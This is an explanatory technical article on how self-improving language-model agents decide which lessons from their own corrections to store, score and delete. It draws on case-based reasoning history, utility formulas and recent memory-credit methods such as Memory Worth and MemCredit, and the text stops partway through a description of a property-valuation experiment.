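# How a self-improving agent decides what to remember from its own corrections

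## Repairs, lessons and the memory that holds them

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps. The model reads the task, issues an action such as a database query or a piece of code, reads the result and issues the next action. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In many agents those weights never change afterwards, so the model carries nothing over from one task to the next. If it makes a mistake and finds the remedy by trial and error, it may well make the same mistake on a later task and have to search for the remedy again.

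A store outside the model can break this pattern. After a failure and its repair, the agent saves a record as text or code, though it is difficult to decide what is worth keeping. When a similar task arrives, the agent looks up the record and adds it to the model's input. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this memory-based self-improvement and adds that experiments have to show whether it improves anything, because what the agent keeps affects both the next task and the records that later tasks leave behind.

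### The agent and its store

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, the ordinary software around the model. The scaffold consists of the prompts, the memory, the tools the model can call, and the control logic that decides what runs when. An agent can improve through changes to either θ or Σ. Retraining the model changes θ, takes time and computing power, and affects everything the model does, whereas a change to the scaffold is usually quicker and easier to undo. In the agents discussed here, θ stays frozen and the memory changes, so an engineer can read what was stored and delete individual items.

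A stored lesson, good or bad, affects an agent's actions only if the agent retrieves it. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates the whole memory store, M, from the part the agent fetches at a given moment, m = Retrieve(M, o), where o is what the agent currently observes. The model chooses its next action based on its standing instructions, o and m.

### From a failure to a stored lesson

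For example, an agent might repair data-import scripts, which load suppliers' files into a company's database. A new file contains the date 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, but the script reads it as 4 March and continues. A few rows later it reaches 25/04/2026 and stops with an error message because there is no month 25. Using that message as feedback, the agent changes the script to read the day first and runs it again. A test then confirms that the loaded rows match the file.

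The change to the script is a repair because it turned a failed attempt into an accepted one. The test is the verifier, which in other settings can be a person, a known answer or a second model acting as judge. The complete record of the task, the actions, the error and the result is an episode, and whatever the agent keeps from it for later use is a lesson. A month later, a different supplier sends a file with the same date order. The agent retrieves the lesson and can set the date order correctly without repeating the search.

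*Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair* (Vo, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes MERIT, a system that runs this loop on database queries. A small frozen model had seven tries to turn each English question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. An evaluator ran each query against the database and reported whether it returned the right answer, returned a wrong one, crashed or timed out. After a failure, fixed rules sorted the error into one of seven types, such as a reference to a column that does not exist. MERIT then fetched up to three earlier successful repairs and one earlier unsuccessful attempt, and the model revised its query.

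In one episode, the model's query used a column that the enrolments table did not have. MERIT retrieved an earlier correction that had added a missing link to the courses table, and the model repaired the new query the same way. The change from failed query to correct query entered the store only after the evaluator had confirmed the answer, and it was available only for later questions. The evaluator compared results with a known answer that the model never saw, which is a more reliable check than most working agents have.

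The experiment included a no-memory baseline, which retried with feedback but had no store, so the store's contribution can be separated from that of retrying. On Spider, a benchmark of 1,034 questions, the model's first queries were right 58.90% of the time, the baseline reached 66.34% and MERIT reached 69.79%. On BIRD, which has larger databases, the figures were 38.40%, 47.35% and 48.44%. Most of the improvement therefore came from repair within the task, and the store added about three and a half points on Spider and one on BIRD. Vo and colleagues regard the Spider gain as clear and the BIRD gain as less certain. They also could not reliably distinguish MERIT's results from those of a simpler version that kept all its records in one pool, without sorting them by error type or success.

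Other agents run the loop in the middle of a task. Sentry (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) runs alongside an agent and examines its last five steps for signs of trouble, such as a repeated search. When it finds some, it retrieves at most five lessons about that kind of failure and uses them to guide the next step. It then examines up to ten further steps. If the agent has dropped the faulty pattern and resumed useful work, Sentry writes a new lesson with fields for the failure type, retrieval labels, the pattern that triggered the failure, and the principle behind the repair. Sentry's verifier has no access to the task's final score, so it can confirm that the agent resumed useful work but not that the task succeeded.

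### Four operations on a store

Ren and colleagues reduce memory handling to four operations familiar from ordinary databases. The agent can add, retrieve, rewrite or delete a lesson.

An agent needs a rule for deciding which new items to add to its memory. *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) gives a general one, which admits a new item c to the library L if a score U(c, L) reaches a threshold δ. The score favours items that were effective and that differ from what the library already holds. Because the score depends on L, a lesson worth adding to an empty library may not be worth adding to one that already holds similar lessons.

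Retrieval usually works by similarity. A separate model, the encoder, turns each text into a long list of numbers, its embedding, in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. For a new task q and a stored problem P, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

sim(q, P) = E(q) · E(P) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(P)‖)

The agent takes the items with the highest values, or all those above a cut-off. According to Ren and colleagues, the main weakness of this method is that the nearest items may share the task's topic but be of no use for the decision at hand. For example, a lesson about dates in delivery notes will score as close to every task about delivery notes, including those whose dates are fine. MERIT partly compensates by combining two scores, three quarters from embeddings and one quarter from a count of shared words, because the exact name of a column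 often matters more than the general subject. What the agent compares also matters. Stocker (2026) reports in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* that CoSTEER, a coding component inside Microsoft's R&D-Agent, searches its records for a similar error, whether or not the tasks were alike.

Rewriting ranges from correcting a single line to consolidation, where the agent condenses several episodes or lessons into a shorter, more general text. Deletion removes what is obsolete or superfluous. Many designs do little of either. MERIT's update rule, for example, only adds to the store. Ren and colleagues describe a trade-off in which admitting too much makes the store return more irrelevant material, while pruning too hard removes knowledge the agent needs.

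### The forms a lesson can take

The agent could store the date repair in several forms. It might keep the whole episode, with the original script, the error message and every attempt. It might keep a reflection, which is a short comment on that episode, such as "I assumed the month came first and should have looked at more rows before choosing." It might keep only a general rule, such as "If any first number in a date column exceeds 12, read the day first." Or it might save a procedure, perhaps a tested function that detects the date order and converts the column.

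Luo and colleagues order these forms of memory by their distance from the original events. The lowest level stores trajectories, each the sequence of observations and actions from one run. Reflection turns a single trajectory into a critique or correction. Experience, in their terms, draws rules from a batch of similar trajectories, and the rules must be much shorter than the trajectories combined.

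Wang and colleagues make a simpler distinction between records of what happened and inferences from them. A record can contain bad actions and mistaken explanations and still be a true account of what the agent did. A rule inferred from records makes a claim about tasks the agent has not seen, and it may depend on a condition of the original task that nobody wrote down. Many systems keep rules because they take less compute to read and are easier to apply.

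A single item can also combine several forms. Each item stored by the data-science agent that Stocker built contains a structured description of the problem, a summary of the solution, the full code and performance figures. A later user, human or machine, can therefore run the code as well as read about it.

### Case-based reasoning

The idea of solving problems from a library of earlier solutions is decades older than language models. Artificial intelligence researchers worked on it in the 1980s as case-based reasoning. They called a stored problem with its solution a case and the collection a case base. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician who examines a patient, remembers another he treated two weeks earlier for similar symptoms, and starts from that diagnosis.

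They divide the work into a cycle of four steps, which later authors have used ever since:

1. Retrieve the case or cases most similar to the new problem.
2. Reuse the old solution, either by copying it or by adapting it to the differences between the two problems.
3. Revise the result, which means testing it and repairing it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with future problems.

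Repairs arise during revision. Aamodt and Plaza point out that the test usually takes place outside the system and that its result can be slow to arrive. A medical treatment, for example, may take months to succeed or fail. In the meantime, the system can keep the case as long as it marks the case as not yet evaluated. Retention involves choosing what information to extract, what form to keep it in and which features to index so that the system can find the case when needed. The case base can also include failures as warnings.

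The first program that fits the description was CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner developed at Yale. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of the former US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Several other programs, including CHEF, were based on its model of memory. CHEF, Kristian Hammond's planner for Szechwan cooking, is Aamodt and Plaza's best example of repair.

CHEF made a new recipe by modifying an old one, then verified it with an internal simulation of cooking. If the dish failed to meet one of its goals, CHEF used its knowledge of causes and effects to explain why, and a repair module added steps to remove the cause. CHEF stored the repaired recipe under the goals it met and the problems it avoided. It also stored the failure under the features that had predicted it. When a later request had the same features, CHEF could predict the problem and plan around it before running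 the simulation.

CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, reused past cases to save time. When none of them led to a correct diagnosis, it worked out the answer from a detailed causal model, which was slow, and stored the result as a new case.

This method carries over to language-model agents with little change. Hatalis and colleagues define a case for such agents as a problem, a solution, an outcome and metadata, which can include the case's origin. The agent uses embeddings to retrieve cases, and the language model adapts the old solution to the new problem. CHEF's adaptations relied on cooking knowledge that someone had to write by hand. A language model already has knowledge of many domains, which makes the method far easier to apply, but the language model's explanation of a failure is a guess that isn't backed by a causal model.

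### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) was an early and influential application of the idea to language models. In this system, an actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. A third component, itself a language model, reads the attempt and the score and writes a comment on what went wrong. The comment goes into memory, and the actor reads it before the next try. Shinn and colleagues presented this as a form of reinforcement learning in which written advice replaces changes to the weights.

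On ALFWorld, a set of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the agent retried the tasks it had failed over a dozen rounds and completed 130. Without reflections, it stopped improving after six or seven rounds. The evaluator was a crude rule that triggered a reflection when the agent had repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or had taken more than thirty actions. On questions that required reasoning over several documents, writing a reflection raised accuracy by eight percentage points more than rereading the last attempt did.

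Reflexion held only one to three comments in memory, which it used for further attempts at the same task, so the question of what to keep hardly came up. That question arose once agents began to carry lessons over to different tasks. Among the systems that Ji and colleagues compare, AWM extracts reusable workflows from past runs and ACE maintains a growing "playbook" of advice, while ExpeL and ReasoningBank select some of their stored lessons for each new task.

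### Six lessons about data files

Suppose that the data-import agent has been at work for some months and that its store holds six lessons.

Lesson a is the general repair for dates that put the day before the month, and it works for any file. Lessons b and c are narrower versions that the agent wrote after problems with invoices and with files from one branch office. Lesson b mentions only invoices, and c mentions only that office. Lesson d applies to a single supplier's file, which repeats its header line halfway down, and it removes the second header. Lessons e and f record the same currency repair in different words. Both convert amounts that use a comma as the decimal sign. The agent repaired this fault twice and stored a lesson each time without checking whether it already had one.

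All six lessons came from repairs that passed their tests, but a store like this can still go wrong in many ways. Some lessons take more work to search and read than they ever save. The agent may delete d because it rarely needs it, and then have no remedy when that supplier's next file arrives. Retrieval returns only a few lessons, so duplicates such as e and f can crowd out one that the task requires. The agent may mistake an unusual but valid lesson for an error, or an error for a valid exception. A weak test may accept a repair that stops the error message but loads the wrong data. Lessons that raise the success rate can also lead the agent to skip a safeguard. Lesson a is correct, but it does damage if the agent applies it to an American file. When the agent merges a, b and c into one text, it may leave out the condition that made them true. An attacker may plant a lesson. If a lesson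 proves false after a year of use, nobody can remove its effects without a record of what the agent derived from it.

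## Utility: what a stored lesson is worth and how to measure it

A lesson learned to improve an agent's performance can make it worse, even if the lesson is correct. This is called the utility problem. Researchers encountered it in the late 1980s with PRODIGY, a program that solved planning problems by searching for a sequence of actions that reached the goal. Steven Minton's learning component added control rules, which picked out promising branches of the search and ruled out hopeless ones. The rules were logically sound, yet PRODIGY sometimes became slower as it learned more of them. Francis and Ram explain in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems* that the program had to compare all its rules with the current state at every step of the search. Once there were enough rules, these comparisons took more time than the rules saved.

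### Minton's formula

Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, put the condition for useful knowledge in terms of totals. The benefits of applying a piece of knowledge, added up over time, must exceed the costs of testing whether it applies. Minton then made this into a score for each item, which Smyth and Keane, in *Remembering To Forget*, give as:

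Utility = (application frequency × average savings) − match cost

The program incurs the match cost on every problem, because it has to check whether the item applies, but it gets the savings only on the problems where the item does apply.

Suppose the data-import agent takes 2 seconds per file to check one lesson. Lesson a, the general date repair, applies to one file in ten and saves 300 seconds of trial and error each time. Its utility is 0.10 × 300 − 2 = 28 seconds per file. Lesson d, for the supplier whose header line repeats, also saves 300 seconds but applies to only one file in 200. Its utility is 0.005 × 300 − 2 = −0.5 seconds per file, so by this formula it should be deleted. Deleting it is sensible if the agent can work out the header repair again when it needs to. If it can't, the formula leaves out lesson d's most important benefit, which is that the agent can make the repair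 at all.

PRODIGY kept such an estimate for every rule and discarded the rules that took more time than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf's review of Minton's book on the system (*Book Review*, 1991), about 20% of the rules typically survived. With those rules, PRODIGY solved problems two to three times faster than without learning, close to its speed with handwritten rules.

An item's utility also depends on the rest of the store. Smyth and Keane point out that as a knowledge base grows, each item tends to apply less often, so its utility falls and the formula indirectly limits the size of the store. *The Role of Forgetting in Learning* (Markovitch and Scott, 1988) reports the same dependence in a program that learned to find its way through state spaces, which are networks of possible situations. Most of what the program learned had negative value, even though it was correct and came from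 solving similar problems. *Knowledge Considered Harmful* (Scott and Markovitch, 1990) concludes that the harm from redundant knowledge is a property of the whole knowledge base, so a procedure that minimises it has to consider every possible subset, which means 64 subsets for six lessons and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

Markovitch and Scott also found that forgetting at random could sometimes improve performance substantially. Smyth and Keane credit them with the broader observation that random deletion is often as effective as more principled and more demanding methods. If most items do more harm than good, a random choice will usually remove a harmful one, and it requires no measurement. A new rule for pruning an agent's store should therefore have to beat random deletion of the same number of lessons.

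Smyth and Keane stress that the result has a limit. PRODIGY could always search from scratch, so a bad deletion only slowed it down. In a case-based system without that fallback, a bad deletion may leave the system unable to solve a problem.

### Swamping

Francis and Ram use the word swamping for the most common kind of utility problem, in which the cost of retrieval outgrows the savings. Their analysis gives the point at which it begins. Let a problem take C steps of search without learned knowledge and C′ steps with it, let R be the ordinary cost of a step, and let ΔR be the extra cost of one lookup in the learned library. A program that consults its control rules at every step is worse off when

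(C − C′) × R < C′ × ΔR

A case-based system looks up a case once per problem and then adapts it, so its condition is

(C − C′) × R < ΔR

Suppose that each search step takes one unit of time and that learning cuts the search from 1,000 steps to 100, saving 900 units. The rule-based program, which does a lookup at every step, loses its advantage once each lookup takes more than 9 units. The case-based system does one lookup per problem, so that lookup can take up to 900. On a machine that checks items one after another, lookup time grows with every item stored, but the time saved can never exceed the length of the original search. A store that grows forever will therefore eventually make either program slower than it was before learning. Better indexing postpones that point, and a program that needs only a limited set of items may never reach it.

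Language-model agents differ in the same way. Retrieving lessons at the start of a task adds a single lookup, while retrieving them before every action adds one per action.

### What a lesson costs a language model

With embeddings and a good index, searching even a large store takes little time. The larger problems come after retrieval. A retrieved lesson uses up one of the few available slots. Its text also takes up room in the model's input, and the model has to process that text at every step where it is present. The lesson can also lead the model to follow advice that is irrelevant to the current decision.

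*MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store. When the agent received as much of its own history as would fit, it read an average of 599 tokens of memory per decision (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes) and scored 0.356. With a selection averaging 152 tokens, it scored 0.612. The longer input clearly didn't help, but distraction may not explain the whole gap, because the cut-off history may have left out useful items.

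Old lessons are a particular problem when the environment changes. Mi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Darwinian Memory*, built a memory for agents that operate phone apps, and they use the term context pollution for outdated records that mislead the model. Their system prunes stored action sequences by a score with three factors:

S = [ln(1 + n) + v] × D × 1/(1 + γK)

Here n is the number of times the agent has reused the sequence, v is a bonus that protects new sequences, and D shrinks when the sequence has gone unused for a long time. K is the number of failures that a check found after use, and γ sets how much they lower the score. With γ = 1, three failures cut the score to a quarter.

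Like Minton's, the score uses frequency, but it has no term for average savings. A sequence that the agent often reuses will score well even if the agent would have done equally well without it. Xiong and colleagues also delete stored records according to their past usefulness, which requires a way to tell whether a record was useful. For a language-model agent, the savings term should be the difference between the same agent's performance with and without the lesson, but most agents observe only one of the two.

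### Memory Worth

Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, proposes a measure that makes do with the outcomes an agent already sees. It is called Memory Worth and needs two counters per lesson. When the agent retrieves lesson m and the task succeeds, the success counter rises, and when the task fails, the failure counter rises. The score is the share of successes:

MW(m) = hits⁺(m) / (hits⁺(m) + hits⁻(m))

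A lesson the agent has never retrieved gets a score of 0.5. If the agent retrieves k lessons together, each lesson's counter rises by a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The weights can be equal, at 1/k each, or larger for lessons that matched the task better.

Simsek keeps both counters because the ratio alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A lesson with 80 successes and 20 failures has the same score, 0.80, as one with 8 and 2. Suppose each retrieval adds one to either counter, and a lesson has no effect on tasks that succeed half the time anyway. The lesson would still have eight or more successes in ten retrievals about 5.5% of the time, so about 55 of a thousand useless lessons would score at least 0.80 by luck. With a hundred retrievals, the chance of 80 or more successes is below one in a billion.

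Simsek therefore classes a lesson as uncertain until the agent has retrieved it often enough, and warns against deleting it before then. After that, the lesson is classed as high-value, mixed or low-value by its score. In the experiments, the minimum was ten retrievals and the boundaries between classes were scores of 0.60 and 0.40.

Another way to handle small counts is to pull the estimated rate towards the average. Mi and colleagues do this for the plans their agent generates, estimating a plan's failure rate as (F + M × T)/(F + S + M), where F and S are the plan's failures and successes, T is the failure rate across all plans, and M sets the strength of the pull. With T at 0.5 and M at 10, a plan with 80 successes and 20 failures has an estimated success rate of 0.77, and one with 8 successes and 2 failures has 0.65.

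### What the score converges to

Simsek proves that, as the number of episodes grows, MW(m) converges with probability 1 to p⁺(m), the probability that a task succeeds given that the agent retrieved m. The theorem lists six assumptions:

- A1, stationarity: the joint distribution of retrieval and outcome stays the same across episodes.
- A2, exploration: whatever happened before, the agent retrieves m with at least some fixed probability δ > 0 in each episode.
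- A3, conditional independence: given the history so far, whether the agent retrieves m is independent of whether the episode succeeds.
- A4, bounded outcomes: each episode is either a success or a failure.
- A5, minimum weight: whenever the agent retrieves m, its weight is at least some fixed positive number.
- A6, constant success rate: given any history, the probability of success when the agent retrieves m is p⁺(m).

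A3 is too strong. If retrieving lesson m is independent of success, the success rate with m equals the agent's overall success rate. If this held for every lesson, all their scores would converge to the same value and Memory Worth could not rank them.

The proof does not use A3. A2 and A5 imply that m's total weight grows without limit. For each episode that retrieves m, the weighted deviation is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus p⁺(m), multiplied by the episode's weight. By A6, this deviation averages zero given the past, so a version of the law of large numbers makes the sum of the deviations negligible next to the total weight, and the weighted success rate converges to p⁺(m). The theorem therefore holds for lessons that do affect the outcome, as long as their success rates do not drift.

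Simsek first tested Memory Worth under favourable conditions, using 100 simulated lessons that each had a hidden utility between 0 and 1. In every episode the program drew eight lessons at random, and the chance of success was the average of their utilities plus a little noise. Read literally, A3 fails here as well, because drawing a good lesson raised the chance of success, although Simsek describes it as holding exactly because retrieval was random. Even so, the ranking by Memory Worth came to resemble the ranking by hidden utility. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.66 after 2,000 episodes and 0.89 after 10,000.

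The program needed so many episodes because each lesson had only an eighth of the influence on the result. Replacing a worthless lesson with a perfect one raised the chance of success by 12.5 percentage points, so the true values of p⁺ ranged only from about 0.44 to 0.56. After 10,000 episodes the program had drawn each lesson about 800 times, but the standard error was still nearly 0.02. A working agent that had completed only a few hundred tasks would rank its lessons much less accurately. Simsek's boundaries of 0.40 and 0.60 also lie outside that range of true values, so a useful cut-off has to depend on how many lessons share the credit for each result and how often tasks succeed.

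### Hard tasks and constant companions

A real agent retrieves the lessons that match its current task, so a lesson about corrupted files will appear mainly when files are corrupted. The agent will fail more often on those tasks regardless of which lessons it reads. Random retrieval instead spreads each lesson evenly over easy and difficult tasks.

Simsek simulated this with 70 general lessons of varying utility and 30 specialist lessons, all with a high utility of 0.85. Easy tasks had a base success rate of 0.78 and used only the general lessons, while hard tasks had a base rate of 0.28 and used both kinds. Failures caused by the difficulty of the tasks therefore counted against the specialist lessons. The rank correlation between Memory Worth and true utility fell to about −0.33, so an agent that deleted its lowest-scoring lessons would tend to delete the better ones. Counting only hard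 tasks raised the correlation to about 0.14, still far below 0.89. The simulation labelled every task as easy or hard, but a working agent would have to infer the difficulty.

More data does not fix this. The score can converge as the theorem guarantees and still be misleading, because p⁺ reflects the other lessons used alongside a lesson and the tasks it appears in, as well as the lesson's own contribution.

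A similar error occurs when the agent always retrieves certain lessons together. In a simulation, Simsek paired a lesson of utility 0.90 with one of utility 0.05. When the two always appeared together, their counters recorded the same episodes and both scores settled at about 0.49. When the better lesson appeared alone in 10% of episodes, the scores were still only 0.496 and 0.490. They began to separate meaningfully at 30%, though that figure is specific to the simulation. Zito-Wolf noted a related problem in PRODIGY, where poor rules diluted the savings credited to good ones, so the program rated some rules wrongly.

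A further simulation used real sentences and embedding-based retrieval. Success meant that the retrieved text contained the right keywords. One stored fact about Czechoslovakia was correct for the first 100 episodes and wrong afterwards. Its Memory Worth score fell from about 0.97 to 0.40 by around episode 300 and to 0.17 by episode 3,000. The decline was slow because the early successes remained in the fact's counter. Memory Worth did not distinguish a general note on Python lists, which was no help with reversing one, from a lesson that did help. The encoder placed the two close together, the agent retrieved both, and both finished at 0.77.

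Simsek simulated a feedback loop in which lessons with higher scores appeared more often. The rank correlation still reached almost 0.90, even with no forced exploration. A lesson with an undeserved high score appeared more often, failed more often, and lost its lead. The simulation had a stable environment and no specialist lessons, so it doesn't show how the loop affects a good lesson that starts with a run of hard tasks.

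### Leave-one-out replay

To separate a lesson's effect from its circumstances, the agent can run the same task twice. In leave-one-out replay, it starts from the same state with the same model and instructions, once with the full set of retrieved lessons, S, and once with lesson m removed. If V is the score of a run, the lesson's credit is

Δ(m) = V(S) − V(S without m)

Replaying the same task with and without a lesson keeps the difficulty constant, so a lesson for corrupted files doesn't lose credit just because corrupted files are hard. Replay also reveals when a lesson used alongside a useful one contributes nothing, because removing it doesn't change the result. SkillBrew, a system for choosing sets of reusable skills, also relies on this kind of replay.

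The method can give a useful lesson zero credit when the agent also retrieves a duplicate. Suppose the data-import agent retrieves lessons e and f, the two versions of the currency repair. Removing either one changes nothing because the other remains, so both receive zero credit. An agent that deletes every lesson with zero credit will lose the repair, so it should delete one lesson at a time and test again after each deletion. Language models also vary from run to run, so a single run with a lesson and a single run without it can differ by chance. If an agent retrieves five lessons for a task, testing each of them also takes five more runs, which makes the task six times as expensive.

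### MemCredit

Guo and colleagues address the computation that replays require by running them in advance and training a small model to predict their results. Their method, MemCredit, evaluates items from the agent's history within the current task, such as an earlier observation or a failed action, rather than lessons from past repairs. It still addresses the same question of how much credit a remembered item deserves, and it keeps the agent's own model frozen.

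For each test, the program restored a saved state of the simulated environment and had the model choose its next action with and without one memory item. An action scored +1 if it completed the task, −1 if it was not allowed or repeated an earlier failure, and 0 otherwise. An item can look useless when its duplicate is also in the input. To reduce this problem, Guo and colleagues varied the other items in the input, from none to nearly as many as would fit, so that some tests could measure the item without its duplicate. Leave-one-out replay from the full set is one case of this design.

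They collected 1,041 such comparisons from 45 tasks in ALFWorld, the text-based household simulation that Reflexion also used. In 86.9% of them, removing the item made no measurable difference. The average credit was 0.054 overall, but 0.176 after a failure and 0.029 otherwise. Similarity to the current situation had almost no relation to credit (rank correlation −0.011), which counts against retrieving by similarity alone, as many agents do. The scoring accounts for part of the 86.9%, because each comparison covered only one action. An item that led to a sensible first move and a success ten steps later would receive zero credit.

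The trained predictor uses features such as an item's age and type and how much it overlaps with items already selected. Its predictions were only modestly accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.22 on tasks not used in training. During a task, the agent can select items without further replays. It first retrieves candidates by similarity, then repeatedly adds the item with the highest predicted credit per extra token, recalculating after each addition, and stops when nothing worthwhile fits.

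Guo and colleagues tested MemCredit on 134 new ALFWorld tasks with room for 500 tokens of memory. The agent completed 86.57% of the tasks with MemCredit, 65.67% with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, and 82.84% with MemArbiter, an earlier system that selects items by predefined signals. With 750 tokens, it completed 90.30% with MemCredit, 81.34% with BM25 and 85.82% with MemArbiter. On WebShop, MemCredit scored 0.612, compared with 0.586 for MemArbiter, which used nearly three times as many memory tokens.

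Repeated runs of the same ALFWorld configuration varied by up to three percentage points, so the lead over keyword matching is secure, but the lead over MemArbiter, at under four points, is less certain. The lead over keyword matching also held with other models, except that BM25 did marginally better with GPT-5.4 when the agent had 50 steps to finish.

### Hindsight Memory-PRM

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly compare credit from association with credit from intervention in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*. (A PRM, or process reward model, scores individual steps instead of only the final result.) They trained a small language model to manage the memory of long conversations. At each turn, it wrote a new entry, merged the information into an existing one or did nothing. A separate, fixed model later answered questions from the resulting store. Training changed the manager's weights, so the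 agent does not improve through its store alone, but the paper's central deletion test would work for any store.

Ordinary questions worked poorly for that test because several turns of a conversation often contained the answer, so deleting one entry rarely mattered. Jia and colleagues calculated that detecting such small effects would take about 340 repetitions per entry. They therefore generated questions that depended on a single turn, rejecting any that the answering model could answer correctly from general knowledge or from the other turns. Removing the crucial turn produced a wrong answer for 98.7% of these questions, compared with 5.2% of the ordinary ones.

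During training, the program deleted the entry that an answer had cited, then searched the store and had the model answer again. An entry scored 0.3 if the model had retrieved it for a correct answer, 0.6 if the answer also cited it, and 1.0 if the answer became wrong without it. An entry scored −1 if deleting it turned a wrong answer into a right one.

On 975 held-out questions from the LoCoMo benchmark, a manager trained only on overall exam results reached 63.4% accuracy. Adding credit for retrieval and citation raised accuracy to 70.2%, and adding the deletion results raised it to 77.5%. The last comparison is the most informative because the two managers differed only in whether the deletion results counted. When Jia and colleagues shuffled those results among entries, accuracy fell to 70.5%, so the gain depended on knowing which entry had mattered. The 975 questions came from only five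 conversations, but the pattern was almost the same on 400 questions from another benchmark, LongMemEval. The three accuracies there were 66.0%, 72.5% and 79.0%.

Duplicates remained a problem even with purpose-built questions. The answer stayed correct after 32% of deletions, usually because the store held the same or similar information elsewhere. Jia and colleagues therefore left such entries with a credit of 0.6 instead of zero.

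The study also found a way to avoid most of the tests. The models never retrieved about three quarters of the entries, and an entry that no model reads cannot affect an answer. Deleting all of these unretrieved entries changed accuracy by 0.1 points, whereas deleting the 7.2% of entries that answers had cited lowered it by 12.4 points. In a calibration check, whenever deleting an entry changed an answer, that answer had cited the entry. An agent could likewise use its retrieval and citation logs to decide which lessons are worth a replay.

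Even so, the three LoCoMo training runs took 1.6 million calls to a commercial language model and cost about $1,100, and the longer LongMemEval experiment took 9.8 million calls and cost $6,500. Those experiments only required answering questions again, whereas testing a lesson from a repair requires repeating the task from the same starting point. The data-import agent can reload a file into a test database repeatedly, but an agent that has sent a payment or an email cannot undo that and retry without the lesson.

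## Competence: which problems only one lesson can solve

An agent that follows Minton's formula deletes lesson d, the repeated-header repair, even if it could not work out that repair again. Smyth and Keane wrote their 1995 paper about this danger. They distinguish a system's performance (its speed) from its competence (the range of problems it can solve).

When PRODIGY deleted a rule, it risked only performance, since it could always search from first principles. A pure case-based system also risks competence, because deleting the only case that fits a kind of problem makes that kind permanently unsolvable. Utility deletion makes this more likely, because a case unlike all the others seldom applies and so scores low on frequency.

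### Coverage and reachability

The coverage of a case is the set of problems that the system can solve with it. The reachability of a problem is the set of cases that can solve it. Nobody can list every problem that might arrive, so Smyth and Keane treat the case base itself as a sample of future problems. Each stored case then counts both as a solution and as an example of a problem. For a case base C, the two sets become:

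Coverage(c) = {c′ ∈ C : c can solve c′}

Reachable(c) = {c′ ∈ C : c′ can solve c}

"Solve" here includes any adaptation the system can make to the old solution. From these sets, Smyth and Keane derive four categories:

- A pivotal case is one that no other case can solve, so Reachable(c) contains only c. Deleting it always reduces competence.
- An auxiliary case has a coverage set that lies wholly inside the larger coverage set of another case that can solve it. Deleting it costs only speed.
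- Support cases come in groups whose members all have the same coverage. The system can lose any of them as long as one remains.
- A spanning case links regions that other cases cover. Suppose case 2 can solve problems 2 and 3, case 1 can also solve problem 2, and case 3 can solve its own problem. Case 2 is then unnecessary, but it becomes essential if the system deletes case 3.

The printed formula for spanning cases is too broad because every non-pivotal case satisfies it. The formula requires a non-pivotal case to share some coverage with another case that can solve it, and both cases always cover the first case's own problem. The categories work if the system tests for pivotal, auxiliary and support cases first and treats the rest as spanning.

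In the data-import store, lesson a repairs day-first dates in any file, so it covers its own problem and those of b and c. Lesson b applies only to invoices, but it also covers c's problem because the branch office in lesson c happens to send invoices. Lessons c and d each cover only their own problem. The two currency lessons, e and f, cover each other's problems.

A lesson's reachability is the set of lessons whose coverage sets contain it. Lesson a is only in its own coverage set, b is in the coverage sets of a and b, and c is in those of a, b and c.

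| Lesson | Coverage | Reachable from | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, dates in any file | a, b, c | a | pivotal |
| b, dates in invoices | b, c | a, b | auxiliary |
| c, dates from one office | c | a, b, c | auxiliary |
| d, repeated header | d | d | pivotal |
| e, decimal commas | e, f | e, f | support |
| f, decimal commas | e, f | e, f | support |

Lessons a and d are both pivotal, although a is the most widely used lesson in the store and d is among the least used, so you can't tell which lessons are irreplaceable from how often they are used.

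### Footprint deletion

The smallest set of cases with the same competence as the whole case base is its competence footprint. For the six lessons, it consists of a, d and either e or f. Footprint deletion moves the store towards this set. Whenever the store has to lose a case, the policy works down a list:

1. If there are auxiliary cases, delete one of them.
2. If there are none, delete a member of the largest support group.
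3. If there are no support cases either, delete a spanning case.
4. Delete a pivotal case only when nothing else is left.

Within a category, the policy can delete the lesson whose problem the most other lessons can solve, or the one with the least coverage. Both rules pick c before b, since three lessons can solve c's problem and c covers only one problem. After deleting c and b, the policy deletes e or f. Whichever remains becomes pivotal, because no other lesson contains the currency repair.

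The data-import agent can therefore delete half its lessons without losing any competence. If it deleted three lessons at random, it would keep full competence in only 2 of the 20 possible outcomes. But if the store had room for only two lessons, the policy would have to delete a pivotal one, which would be d according to the original coverage sets.

Footprint deletion alone ignores speed, so it might delete a fast, frequently used case and keep a slow one with the same coverage. Smyth and Keane therefore combine it with Minton's utility measure in footprint-utility deletion. The system still uses the categories to select candidates, then deletes the one with the lowest utility. It can use utility to choose between e and f, but not to delete d in order to keep b.

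Recomputing every set after each change would be slow, so Smyth and Keane give shortcuts and acknowledge that the resulting updates are estimates. For instance, when a pivotal case solves a new problem, the system puts the old and new cases into one support group. This can misclassify them. If the agent had used lesson a to solve the invoice problem and then stored b, the shortcut would treat a and b as equals. The policy could later delete a and keep b, which repairs dates only in invoices.

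### The property-valuation experiment

Smyth and Keane tested the policies on a small system that valued homes by comparing them with stored cases. It started with 50 cases, enough to solve all 160 test problems. The system then worked through the problems and stored new cases, up to a limit of 75. After that, it had to delete a case before adding another.

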